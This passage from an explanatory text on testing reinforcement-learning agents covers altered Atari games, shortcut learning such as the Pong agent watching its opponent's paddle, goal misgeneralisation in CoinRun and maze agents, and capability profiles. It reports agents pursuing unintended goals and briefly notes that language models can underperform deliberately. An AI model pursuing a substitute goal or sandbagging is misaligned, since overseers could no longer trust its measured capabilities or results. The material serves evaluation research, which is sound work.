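where δ and β are small numbers chosen by the tester. The left-hand condition requires accurate estimates and the right-hand one requires good play.

For the other two classes, the conditions must hold whatever action a the agent takes first:

|q̂(s, a) − q_π(s, a)| < δ  and  q*(s, a) − q_π(s, a) < β

Here q_π(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy, q̂(s, a) is the agent's estimate of that return, and q*(s, a) is the best return possible after action a. An agent interpolates well if this condition holds in every off-policy state, and extrapolates well if it holds in every unreachable state. A state is on-policy only if the agent reaches it with a probability above another small number, α, and reachable only if some policy does.

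Suppose a tester puts the maze agent in the east passage, four moves from the exit. The best possible return is 0.9³, or about 0.73. If the agent estimates a return of 0.70 and then pushes against a wall until time runs out, it gets 0. Its estimate is off by 0.70 and its return is 0.73 below the best possible, so it fails both conditions. An agent that estimated 0 and pushed against the wall would satisfy the condition on estimates and fail only the one on play.

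Nobody knows the best possible return from every state of a video game. Witty and colleagues therefore measured the total reward an agent collected from a state and the agent's value error, v̂(s) − v_π(s).

### The altered Amidar

Witty and colleagues applied this to Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man. The player moves along a grid of lines and scores the first time it crosses each segment. The game ends when the player touches one of five enemies that patrol the grid. They wrote their own version, called Intervenidar, in which a tester can move the player and the enemies, add lines, or mark any of the 88 segments as already crossed. The enemies follow a fixed timetable, and every training game began in the same state.

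The agent was an improved version of DQN that chose among five movements using the last four frames of the screen. Training continued until its reward stopped improving, after about 50 million actions.

They then produced off-policy states in three ways:

- **Human starts.** Four people played 30 games each. The researchers selected 75 of the longer recordings and let the agent take over at nine points in each, from step 100 to step 900.
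- **Agent swaps.** A different trained agent played first, and the agent under test took over partway through.
- **Random actions.** The agent played normally for a while, made 10 or 20 random moves, and then carried on.

None of these methods requires changing the game's program, but each has a weakness. A second agent may play so similarly to the first that its states are still on-policy for the first. A state from a human game differs from the agent's usual states in many ways at once, so a tester who sees the agent fail there can't tell which difference caused the failure.

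To create unreachable states, Witty and colleagues changed one thing at a time before play began. They removed one to four enemies, moved one enemy up to 20 steps along its path, added a vertical line segment, marked up to four segments as already crossed, or started the player elsewhere on the grid. No policy could reach these states in the ordinary game, where, for example, a player cannot have crossed a segment before making a move.

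### Collapse after one filled segment

Crossed segments appear filled in on the screen. In one pair of games, the agent earned about a tenth of the reward when a single segment was filled in before play began. Filled segments and new starting positions were the most damaging changes. After either one, the agent mostly stood still and often lost the game without crossing any segments.

The filled segment should have been harmless, since it leaves the player slightly closer to finishing the level. The enemies keep to their timetable, so the agent could have earned almost the same reward by repeating its moves from an ordinary game. An agent that had only memorised a sequence of moves, like the Brute, would have done this. This agent did respond to the screen, but it played badly when one line looked different.

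This did not show in the agent's value estimates. In the ordinary game, its errors were small and about as often too high as too low. In off-policy and unreachable states, its estimates were consistently too high. One likely reason is that the agent takes whichever action has the highest estimate. Suppose all five actions in an unfamiliar state have a true value of zero, and the network's estimates are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest estimate will then be about 2.3 points too high on average. In a familiar state, training would have corrected an error like this, because the agent would have taken the action and received less reward than estimated.

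Witty and colleagues also found that value error was highest where reward was lowest. They take this as a sign that choosing good actions and judging a state's value go together. They may be right, but part of the relationship follows from how error is calculated. If an agent always predicts 30 points, its error is 0 when it gets 30 and 27 when it gets 3. Still, the estimates were most inflated in the states where the agent did worst, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use an agent's own estimates to detect when it will do badly.

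The researchers then compared the network's internal response to each altered state with its responses to training states. The changes that harmed the agent's performance most produced responses furthest from those in training. The agent seems to have failed because it did not recognise these states. An agent can also make the opposite error, mistaking a new state for a familiar one and responding wrongly.

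### Agents trained on the altered games

A lower reward could also mean that the altered game offers less reward or is harder. To check this, Witty and colleagues trained a *benchmark agent* on each kind of change. If an agent that practised with the change does nearly as well as the ordinary agent does in the ordinary game, the change itself can't explain a collapse. The benchmark agents earned these shares of the ordinary agent's reward:

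| Change before play | Benchmark agent's reward |
|---|---|
| One line segment added | 94% |
| Player starts elsewhere | 90% |
| Up to four segments filled in | 77% |
| One enemy moved along its path | 74% |
| One to four enemies removed | 14% |

Most of these figures show that the changed task can be learned. For instance, the same learning algorithm could earn 90% of the usual reward from a new starting position, so an agent that stands still there has failed at a task the algorithm can learn.

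The agent trained with fewer enemies should have matched the ordinary agent's reward for crossing segments, but it earned only 14% as much. Removing an enemy cannot make any sequence of moves more dangerous, so the ordinary agent's usual moves would still earn the same reward. Training probably went wrong, and the paper does not explain why. Perhaps games in which a random set of enemies is missing were harder for the network to learn from.

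Whatever the cause, 14% underestimates what is possible in that game. If we treated it as the maximum, an agent that earned 14% of its usual reward after the enemies disappeared would appear to have no weakness, although a much higher reward was available. The other benchmarks have the same limitation in a milder form, because each is a reward that this algorithm reached, and a better agent might reach more.

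### Fifty random moves at the start

Witty and colleagues tried several ways of training a more robust agent. More training on the same game raised the ordinary score but slightly reduced the reward in altered states. Some smaller networks did a little better than the full-sized one. Starting every training game with 50 random actions helped most, because it spread the agent's experience over more of the grid. This agent earned nearly twice as much reward as the ordinary one from human starts and after all five changes. When an enemy had been moved, it earned almost as much as the benchmark agent.

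Much of the weakness therefore came from narrow experience, and the network could do better with more varied training. This fits the experiment by Weltevrede and colleagues, in which an exploration phase stopped an agent from relying on background colours. But "nearly twice" is relative to a low starting point. If a change had cut the reward to a tenth of its usual level, doubling it would only raise it to a fifth.

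The 2018 results come from one game and one family of networks. They show that an agent can play well and still depend on details a person would barely notice, but they don't show how common this is.

### Making Atari games easier

Delfosse and Blüml (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, looked for the same weakness across many games. Their tool, HackAtari, runs the original Atari programs and overwrites values in the console's memory during play. This lets a tester recolour an object, stop it from moving or keep it from appearing. For example, it can remove the monkeys that attack the player in Kangaroo, or stop the cars in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road.

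Many of the changes make the games easier. A drop in performance on a harder version is weak evidence of a shortcut, because a player with the right skill would probably do worse too. Suppose the skilled player does worse on 60% of harder versions and a player who relies on a shortcut does worse on 90%. A drop then multiplies the odds of a shortcut by only 1.5. On easier versions, the figures might be 5% and 80%, and a drop would multiply the odds by 16. The filled segment in Amidar was a test on an easier version, though Witty and colleagues did not present it as one.

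A change that looks to a researcher like a simplification may not make a game easier to play, so Delfosse and Blüml tested the original and simplified games on about 130 people (the paper gives both 128 and 134). People scored higher on the simplified version of most of the 15 games, so the changes had not made most of the games harder, at least for people.

The agents, by contrast, mostly got worse. One was trained with IMPALA, an algorithm that gathers experience from many copies of a game at once. That agent lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games, but its average across the games was still above human level.

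Both results can be true because the agent started so far ahead in some games. Atari researchers usually report a *human-normalised score*:

(agent's score − random play's score) / (human's score − random play's score)

The human-normalised score is 0 for random play and 1 for human-level play. An agent that scores 10 on a game and loses 60% of that still scores 4, and a few games like that can keep the average above 1, hiding large drops on most games. IMPALA's drops are therefore evidence that its play is brittle, but not that its overall level of play on the simplified games is low.

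Overwriting memory can only change what is stored there. HackAtari can't move the ladders in Kangaroo, for example, because they are part of the program. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) avoid this limit by rewriting more than 45 Atari games from scratch, so testers can move the ladders, change the rules or turn a bonus into a penalty. The team trained agents with PPO on 15 of the rewritten games and tested them on modified versions without further training. The agents usually did worse and rarely improved. In Kangaroo and Bank Heist, agents also found the same shortcuts as in the original games, so those shortcuts probably don't depend on some quirk of the old programs.

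### The Pong agent and its opponent

The best-understood shortcut in this line of work comes from the Atari game Pong, a simple version of table tennis in which each player moves a paddle up and down one side of the screen to return a ball. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. An agent can therefore put its own paddle in roughly the right place by watching the opponent's.

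*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a DQN agent that easily beat the computer at Pong but could not return the ball when the researchers hid the computer's paddle. A player who follows the ball should not need to see the opponent to return it, which suggests that the agent relied on the opponent's paddle to position its own. The researchers had also made importance maps, which show the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's decisions, and these highlighted the ball and both paddles. But the maps were also consistent with an agent that looked at the opponent in order to aim past it. Delfosse and Blüml found that agents also miss the ball when the opponent is visible but easier to beat.

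Hiding the paddle changes two things, however. It removes the cue, and it produces a screen unlike any that the agent has seen. The agent may follow the ball perfectly well and fail only because the picture is unfamiliar. The predictions for three possible agents show which further tests would help:

| Agent | Opponent hidden | Opponent visible but still | Score display recoloured |
|---|---|---|---|
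| Follows the ball on any screen | Returns the ball | Returns the ball | Returns the ball |
| Uses the opponent's paddle | Misses | Misses | Returns the ball |
| Follows the ball, but fails on unfamiliar screens | Misses | Could go either way | Misses |

Only recolouring the score display clearly separates the agent with the shortcut from the one that fails on unfamiliar screens. A better test would move the opponent's paddle to the top of the screen while the ball is at the bottom. An agent that uses the opponent should then go up. That specific wrong move would be much stronger evidence than a miss, because a confused agent could miss in any direction. Moving the pill in the T-shaped maze worked for the same reason, because agent A went to the end that matched the floor instead of wandering about.

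Researchers can also change the cue during training. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) used a custom version of Pong with two kinds of opponent. One always followed the ball. The other followed the ball only when it was approaching, and moved up or down at random while the ball was travelling towards the agent. The second opponent's paddle was therefore useless as a guide when the agent most needed one to get into position.

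The partly random opponent was surprisingly hard to learn against. The standard agent never scored more than 15 points, even after 10,000 rounds of training. The study suggests that agents trained against the other opponent use its paddle as an extra indicator of the ball's position and generalise poorly as a result. Both opponents look the same on the screen, so this comparison avoids the problem with hiding the paddle. It also indicates that the shortcut comes from the training games and that Pong agents are not bound to learn it.

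### Unfamiliar pictures

The drops on games other than Pong may have other causes. In JAXtari, Delfosse and colleagues tried to reproduce the look and rules of each game closely, and agents trained from scratch on the new versions learned much as they did on the originals. Yet they say that an agent trained on one version can't simply be moved to the other, because small differences between the programs are enough to disrupt its play. These differences don't make the game harder or remove a misleading cue, and a person would hardly notice them, so unfamiliarity alone can apparently cause a large drop.

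To measure how much of a drop in performance is due to unfamiliarity, a tester can also make a change of similar size that has no bearing on the task. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes such a test in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The researchers changed the colour of the bricks in one condition, and the score display and the wall above in another, which altered a similar number of pixels. They ran both tests on ten agents for each of four algorithms after every million steps of training. If an agent did equally badly in both conditions, the problem would probably be the unfamiliar picture. If it did badly only with recoloured bricks, it would be relying partly on their colour.

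Changing only colours is a simpler but weaker control. *Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used HackAtari to test agents on Breakout with five paddle colours and five brick colours, giving 25 combinations. Most of these don't change the game's difficulty. Black is an exception because a black paddle is invisible against the black background, which would make the game harder for a person too.

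A tester with access to the network can also compare its internal response to the altered state with its responses in training, as Witty and colleagues did in Amidar. If the response is far from all those in training, unfamiliarity is the more likely explanation. If it is close to one of them and the action is wrong, the agent has probably treated two different situations as the same, as an agent with a shortcut would. This is only a rough guide, because there is no natural threshold for "far".

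### Giving the agent objects instead of pixels

If unfamiliar pictures are the problem, an agent that doesn't receive pictures might avoid it. *Object-centred* agents receive a list of the objects on the screen, with their types, positions and speeds, so a red car and a blue car can be the same input.

Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, show that this isn't enough. They trained agents on 13 Atari games and tested them on HackAtari's versions without further training. One of their object-centred agents used a transformer, a type of neural network that can relate the items in a list to one another, and received positions measured from a fixed corner of the screen. It lost 30% of its score on the altered games. It was also worse than an agent that learned from pixels on the original games, with a human-normalised score of 0.54 compared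 with 0.69. (These are averages over the middle half of the results, which limits the effect of a few extreme games.)

The team then measured every position and speed relative to an important object, usually the player, and kept the network and settings the same. The loss on altered games fell from 30% to 4%, and the score on the original games rose to 1.10.

In Asterix, for example, the player collects objects that cross the screen in rows. If coordinates are measured from the corner of the screen, a cauldron five pixels to the player's right is a different input at every position. The agent has to learn to move right separately for each one, and if the whole scene shifts, it faces positions it has never dealt with. If coordinates are measured from the player, the input is the same everywhere.

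The loss is based on the share of performance that the agent keeps:

(score on altered game − minimum score) / (score on original game − minimum score)

For example, an agent whose score drops from 200 to 140 in a game with a minimum score of 0 loses 30%. Derstroff and colleagues used different agents and a different selection of games from Delfosse and Blüml, and summarised the results differently, so the 30% is not directly comparable with IMPALA's losses.

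Both versions of the agent trained on the same games for the same rewards, so any misleading patterns in those games were available to both. Shortcuts may still have caused a substantial part of the 30%, because relative coordinates may discourage them as well as make positions more familiar. In Pong, these coordinates give the agent the height of the ball relative to its own paddle, which is exactly what it needs, so the opponent's paddle becomes a less convenient guide than the ball. The experiment shows that the way this kind of agent receives its input can account for most of the drop, but it doesn't show whether the new coordinates solved the problem of unfamiliar positions or that of shortcuts.

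This weakens any claim that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning inevitably fail on simplified games. An agent that keeps 96% of its score still differs from most of the people in the 2025 study, who improved, but the gap is small.

### People can adapt during the test

HackAtari's tests are *zero-shot*, meaning that the agent gets no training on the altered game. Its network stays fixed however many times it fails, whereas a person who misses the ball twice can try something else. People also start with years of experience of roads, ladders and balls, while the agent has experience of only one game.

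Some of the gap may therefore reflect learning during the test. One control would be to score only people's first attempt, before they have had time to adjust. Another would be to let the agent keep learning on the altered game and compare it with an untrained agent. If the untrained agent needs 10 million steps to play well and the trained one recovers in 100,000, most of what the trained agent had learned was still useful; if both need 10 million, very little of it was. The standard procedure for these tests, which JAXtari also follows, does not include this further training. JAXtari would make the comparison quick, since an agent can complete 100 million steps from pixels in under an hour on a single graphics processor.

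Witty and colleagues ran a similar experiment in Amidar for a different purpose. They changed how the enemies moved, froze the network's image-processing layers, and retrained the rest for 25 million steps. The agents that had trained with random opening moves did better in altered states, but they were not consistently better after this retraining. Coping with a change immediately and learning quickly from it seem to be separate strengths, and a zero-shot test measures only the first.

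In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in practice with a low-cost robot. Even small differences between the robot's training conditions and those in which it later ran could make its policy significantly worse. They address this by letting the robot keep learning while it is in use.

Delfosse and Blüml's results support a narrower claim than the one about intelligence in their title. Agents trained on one version of a game often do much worse on an easier version, where most people do better. There is good evidence that a shortcut causes the drop in Pong. In the other games, the drop alone doesn't show whether the cause is a shortcut or an unfamiliar picture, and neither explanation shows how quickly the agent could recover with practice. The drop matters to someone who plans to run a fixed agent, whatever the cause, but someone who wants to repair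 the agent needs to know the cause to choose between varying the misleading cue, changing the form of the input and allowing more learning.

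## Telling a missing ability from a different goal

A failure is evidence that an agent lacks an ability only if the agent was pursuing the task. For example, the fear-water frog that never jumps onto a log may still be able to jump.

### Two failures of one agent

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a 3D world in an order it didn't know at the start. It trained alongside a bot that visited them in the right order, so following the bot was a good strategy. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead paired it with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the bot expertly around the obstacles and was penalised repeatedly. It scored far worse than random play, even though its input included the penalties.

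The upside-down view caused a loss of skill, while the misleading bot caused *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal other than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines it as acting in a goal-directed way while earning little of the intended reward. Shah and colleagues add that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new situation. They provisionally count an agent as capable if it could learn to do the task well with little extra training compared with learning it from scratch. Without this condition, the definition would also cover an agent that pursues the wrong goal because it can't do the intended task.

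### CoinRun with the coin moved

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels of CoinRun, a game in which a character runs past obstacles to a coin at the right-hand end. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random, reachable place. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

An agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident, so the number of coins it collects is a poor measure of its goal. The researchers instead counted how often the agent missed the coin and reached the end, and compared this with the rate for a policy that acts as if the coin were invisible. Separately, on levels like those in training, they counted how often the agent died or got stuck, which they treated as failures of capability.

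The agent missed the coin less often than the coin-blind baseline, so the coin may have influenced it somewhat. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and found almost no influence, since their agent earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a similar agent on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a program that pressed right, right and up, or right and down at random. They think the difference may just come from the agent avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. The coin seems to have had little to do with the agent's behaviour, but a tester who saw only the 59% might conclude that it was a mediocre coin collector.

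The agent may instead have been pursuing the goal "run right" or "run to the wall at the end", since both fit these results. To tell these goals apart, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, which favours "run right".

Value estimates were a useful clue to what the fear-water agent had failed to learn, but this agent's estimates would have led a tester to the wrong goal. They were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. PPO, the algorithm used here, trains one part of the network to choose actions and another to estimate values, and the two parts had apparently learned different things.

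### Cheese, gems and keys

CoinRun mostly requires running in one direction, so Langosco and colleagues also used mazes, where the route to a given place is different each time. In the first maze task, a mouse had to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner during training. The mouse still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

In the second maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a random position. The test maze contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs (excluding those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem). This is goal misgeneralisation if the designer wanted the agent to reach lines, but correct generalisation if the designer wanted it to reach yellow things. Nothing in the agent's training distinguished the two goals.

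These agents followed colour over shape, but a result for one line and one gem probably doesn't tell us much about colour and shape in general. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring in mazes. They found that shape generally had more influence than colour on which new objects the agents went to. Some features also had much more influence than others, with the × shape having the most and black the least.

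Agents trained first on one object and then on another often kept a preference for features of the first. A tester who knows only an agent's latest training task may therefore misjudge its goal.

Langosco and colleagues also built a maze with keys and chests, where opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display. The agent pursued keys as if they were worth having for themselves, although they had only been a useful step towards the reward.

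### How much variety prevents it

Langosco and colleagues tested whether more varied training would reduce goal misgeneralisation by training CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of levels. Random placement in just 2% of training levels reduced it greatly, and larger shares reduced it further.

When Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position slightly, placing it anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in a level. The mouse in the cheese maze needed more variation. As Langosco and colleagues widened the region where the cheese could appear during training, the mouse found it more often in other places, but it kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

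The threshold also differs from 2% in other environments. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) varied the share of levels that separate the intended goal from its substitute in three simple grid mazes. With ordinary training, agents pursued the wrong goal until that share reached about 10% in two of the mazes and about 1% in the third.

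They also prove that this can happen even when training nearly succeeds. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in a share α of training levels. An agent that always goes to the corner loses nothing when the cheese is there and at most 1 when it isn't, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. With α = 0.01, an agent that ignores the cheese can be within 0.01 of the best possible return. Training that stops slightly short of that return may therefore produce such an agent, despite its excellent training record.

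As a remedy, they tested training more on levels with high *regret*, the gap between the best possible return and what the agent gets. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese has moved, so it trains on those levels more often. In the maze with cheese in the corner, every version of this method worked when only 1% of the original levels separated the goals. But the method needs a good estimate of the best possible return. In a maze with keys and chests, one version with poor estimates did worse than ordinary training.

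All of these methods need rewards from levels where the two goals differ. Armstrong and colleagues tried to do without such rewards. Their agent first trained with the coin at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, spending 50 steps in each and receiving no reward information. An algorithm called ACE compared what the agent saw there with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training. It produced two candidate goals, which matched "reach the end" and "get the coin".

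The standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two candidates got it in 65.42%, and the figure rose to 71.70% when a person looked at one picture for each candidate and chose the right one. This suggests that an agent can learn the intended goal from unrewarded levels, though the better result relied on one human choice. ACE is proprietary and the results come from the company behind it, so they are harder for others to check.

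### Maximising a reward or minimising its negative

So far we have assumed that the agent is reasonably good at pursuing something. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't justify this assumption. They were writing about inferring what people want, but their argument applies to any policy.

They split a policy into two parts. One is a reward function R, which describes what the agent is after. The other is a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. An observer sees only the result, p(R). Now let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

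(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

If p is a perfect maximiser, −p is a perfect minimiser. At the junction of the grey maze, going west has a value of 0.73 and going east 0.43, so a maximiser goes west. If we negate all the rewards, the values become −0.73 and −0.43, and a minimiser also goes west. We can describe the agent as seeking the exit with perfect skill, or as wanting to avoid the exit but always choosing the worst possible move for that goal. Both descriptions predict the same move in every state of every maze, so we can't tell them apart by testing the agent in more mazes.

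Many other pairs of planner and reward function also fit, because a planner that ignores its reward and outputs the observed moves is compatible with any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Preferring simpler pairs does not rule out these alternatives, because the negated pair is about as simple as the original, and the planner that ignores its reward belongs to one of the simplest pairs of all.

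Claims about capability depend on what the planner would do with a different reward, and the observed policy isn't enough to determine that.

Moving the coin helps show whether the agent is pursuing it only if the tester assumes that the agent is reasonably competent. Under that assumption, an agent that runs past a coin it could easily reach probably isn't pursuing the coin. Otherwise, it may be pursuing the coin very badly. The test alone doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because they already assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every state.

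Armstrong and Mindermann accept that added assumptions can narrow the choice. They call these assumptions normative because observations can't supply them. It seems more reasonable to assume that a trained agent is competent than that a person is, since the tester knows what the agent was rewarded for and can see that it gets past monsters and lava. It would be odd for an agent to get past these hazards while failing at some unrelated goal.

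A tester can also redirect the agent with a little training. In the ACE experiment, the more successful agent trained on its chosen goal for only 100,000 steps, compared with 200 million for the standard agent. It then collected clearly more coins, which suggests that it already had much of the skill it needed. The negated description still fits, because the agent could now be minimising the negative of its new reward, but it predicts the same behaviour. Someone who wants to know how quickly the agent can learn to collect coins can therefore ignore it.

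We can also look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by losing. In this hand, those two rewards are exact negatives of each other. Her call is consistent with either goal, but we may be able to tell them apart if we can read her decision procedure. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she seems to want the money. If she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half, she seems to want to lose. This only works if we know what the quantities in the procedure stand for, which is often hard to establish in a neural network.

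### What the word "goal" predicts

Shah and colleagues define behaviour as consistent with a goal if the agent does the corresponding task well. This definition doesn't require the agent to represent the goal internally or to want anything, so it avoids part of the objection that a trained policy is just a rule for choosing actions and that calling something its "goal" adds nothing. But describing a policy in terms of a goal is still useful only if the description predicts something.

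Saying that the agent has a goal adds little in CoinRun to the description "runs right and avoids obstacles". It adds more in the cheese maze, where the agent needs different moves in each layout to reach the top right corner. If we say that the agent's goal is the corner, we can predict where it will end up in a new maze, which we couldn't do from a fixed list of moves.

Langosco and colleagues calculate whether a path is more probable for an agent heading for some goal or for a "device", a fixed rule that reacts to whatever is in front of it. They tested this on paths they generated themselves in a small grid world, not on the behaviour of trained agents. The probability of goal-directed behaviour was 99.99% for paths that went efficiently to the wrong square, and about 7% for paths that wandered at random until they happened to meet a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible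 in larger environments.

The best evidence that goals help with prediction comes from Brown and Young. They tested each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and gave each object a score for that agent. The probability that the agent goes to A rather than B is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose A scores 2, B scores 1 and C scores 0. The formula predicts that the agent will choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. It also predicts that the agent will choose A over C 88% of the time, even if nobody has tested that pair.

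Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted which object the agent would choose more often in the rest. Their predictions were right 89.73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Nothing in training required the agents to have consistent preferences between objects, so this result is good evidence for the description. But they trained only one agent for each training history, and all the agents used the same network design and algorithm.

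### Varying the goal and the difficulty separately

A tester can look for a different goal and a missing skill with two separate changes. For the maze agent, the first change moves the exit but keeps the route about as long and as complicated as before. The second leaves the exit in its usual place relative to the rest of the maze and makes the route harder, for example by adding turns. There are four possible outcomes:

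| Exit moved, same difficulty | Exit in usual place, harder route | What this supports |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The agent pursues the exit and has the skill for both tests |
| Fails | Succeeds | The agent has the skill but probably pursues something else |
| Succeeds | Fails | The agent pursues the exit but lacks the skill for the harder route |
| Fails | Fails | Undecided: it may have a different goal, too little skill or both |

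The tester should record where the agent goes as well as whether it succeeds. If the exit has been moved and the agent walks directly to the old location, that is good evidence of a different goal. If it wanders or gets stuck, the new layout may have confused it, as unfamiliar pictures confused some of the Atari agents.

Keeping the difficulty the same can be hard. In CoinRun, an agent that has run past a coin must turn back to get it, and training with the coin at the right-hand end does little to teach this. An agent that leaves the coin behind may therefore lack the skill to go back for it. A fairer test would put the coin on a ledge in some levels and make the same ledge part of the only route to the end in others. If the agent jumps onto the ledge when it leads to the end but not when it only holds the coin, an inability to make the jump doesn't explain why it misses the coin.

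If the agent fails both tests, the next step is to make the task as easy as possible by moving the exit again, to a spot in plain view two squares from the start. An agent that walks past the exit probably isn't pursuing it, while one that takes it may have failed the earlier tests for lack of skill. A little extra training on the harder version can then show how quickly the agent learns it compared with an untrained agent.

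Even careful tests can't always separate the two causes. Zhao points out that some agents choose their own targets, and that judging whether a target is within reach depends partly on capability. Such an agent may ignore a distant exit because it wrongly judges that it can't reach it. Language models can also underperform deliberately, which a later section discusses.

An agent's goal may also lie somewhere between the intended one and its substitute. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a grid with monsters, where picking up a shield let it destroy a monster. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was useful. In tests lasting 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. It also collected some apples, though fewer than an agent trained on long episodes.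 The share of time such an agent spends on each goal is more informative than whether it succeeds or fails.

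## Estimating several abilities from a battery of tasks

Even when a tester knows that an agent is pursuing a reward, a failure may not show which ability the agent lacks. Suppose the reward rolls behind a wall and the agent doesn't get it. The agent may never have seen the reward clearly, it may have forgotten it, or it may have remembered where it went but run out of time on a roundabout route. A success can also mislead, because an agent that has learned to walk forward and turn left will sometimes find the reward without remembering where it went.

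An agent's success rate on a task that requires several abilities doesn't show how strong each ability is. If sight, memory and navigation work independently with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, and the agent needs all three, it succeeds 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 40.5% of the time. An agent whose three abilities each work with probability 0.74 would have about the same success rate.

Other tasks help narrow down which ability is limiting the agent. Suppose the first agent gets 90% of rewards that are close and visible, 45% of those that are far away and visible, and 40.5% of those that are far away and hidden. Distance halves its success rate, while hiding the reward lowers it by only a tenth, so navigation is the main weakness. Psychologists call a collection of tasks like this a *battery*. The results give a *capability profile*, which is the agent's estimated level of each ability.

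### From demands to abilities and back

A tester can make this kind of comparison across a whole battery at once with a *measurement layout*, a method introduced in 2023. The tester first describes each task by its *task demands*, measurable features that make the task harder by requiring more of one ability, such as the distance to a reward. The tester then chooses *linking functions*, formulas that calculate the probability of success from the agent's abilities and the task's demands.

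The usual linking function is the logistic function of ability minus demand:

σ(ability − demand), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The result is 0.5 if the ability equals the demand, 0.88 if the ability is 2 units higher, and 0.12 if it is 2 units lower. An ability therefore has the same units as its demand. For example, if an agent has a navigation ability of 20 metres, distance alone would make it fail half the time when the reward is 20 metres away.

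When a task requires two abilities, the simplest layout multiplies the two results:

P(success) = σ(navigation − distance) × σ(sight − smallness)

Multiplying means that one ability can't make up for another, so perfect navigation is no use to an agent that can't see where to go.

Suppose a tester is considering two possible profiles for an agent. One is a good navigator with poor sight (navigation 5, sight 1), and the other is a poor navigator with good sight (navigation 1, sight 5). Their chances of success are as follows:

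| Reward | Distance | Smallness | Good navigator | Good sight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far and small | 3 | 3 | 10% | 10% |
| Far and large | 3 | 0 | 64% | 12% |
| Near and small | 0 | 3 | 12% | 64% |

A failure on the far, small reward leaves the odds between the profiles unchanged. If the agent then gets the far, large reward, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of the good navigator by 0.64/0.12, or about 5.3. If it also misses the near, small reward, the odds go up by another factor of 0.88/0.36, or about 2.4. If the odds started even, they are now about 13 to 1.

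The same formula can also predict performance at a distance the tester has never tried. For a large reward at distance 4, the good navigator has a 53% chance of success and the agent with good sight has a 5% chance. Weighting these chances by the odds of each type of agent gives a prediction of 50%.

A real layout covers every combination of ability levels instead of just two. A program draws thousands of combinations in proportion to how well they fit the results, and the tester reports the average and the spread for each ability. A wide spread means the battery has not measured that ability precisely. The darts method described earlier works on the same principle.

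### Why item response theory needs many agents

The logistic formula comes from *item response theory*, which psychologists use to analyse exams. In the theory's simplest form, the chance that a person answers a question correctly is σ(ability − difficulty). The analyst estimates each person's ability and each question's difficulty from the answers.

An analyst can't estimate both an agent's ability and the difficulty of the tasks from that agent's results alone. If the agent passes 30 tasks and fails 20, the analyst can fit the results perfectly by calling the 30 very easy and the 20 very hard, whatever the agent's ability. With results from a thousand agents, the analyst can estimate the relative difficulty of two tasks by comparing how many agents pass each one.

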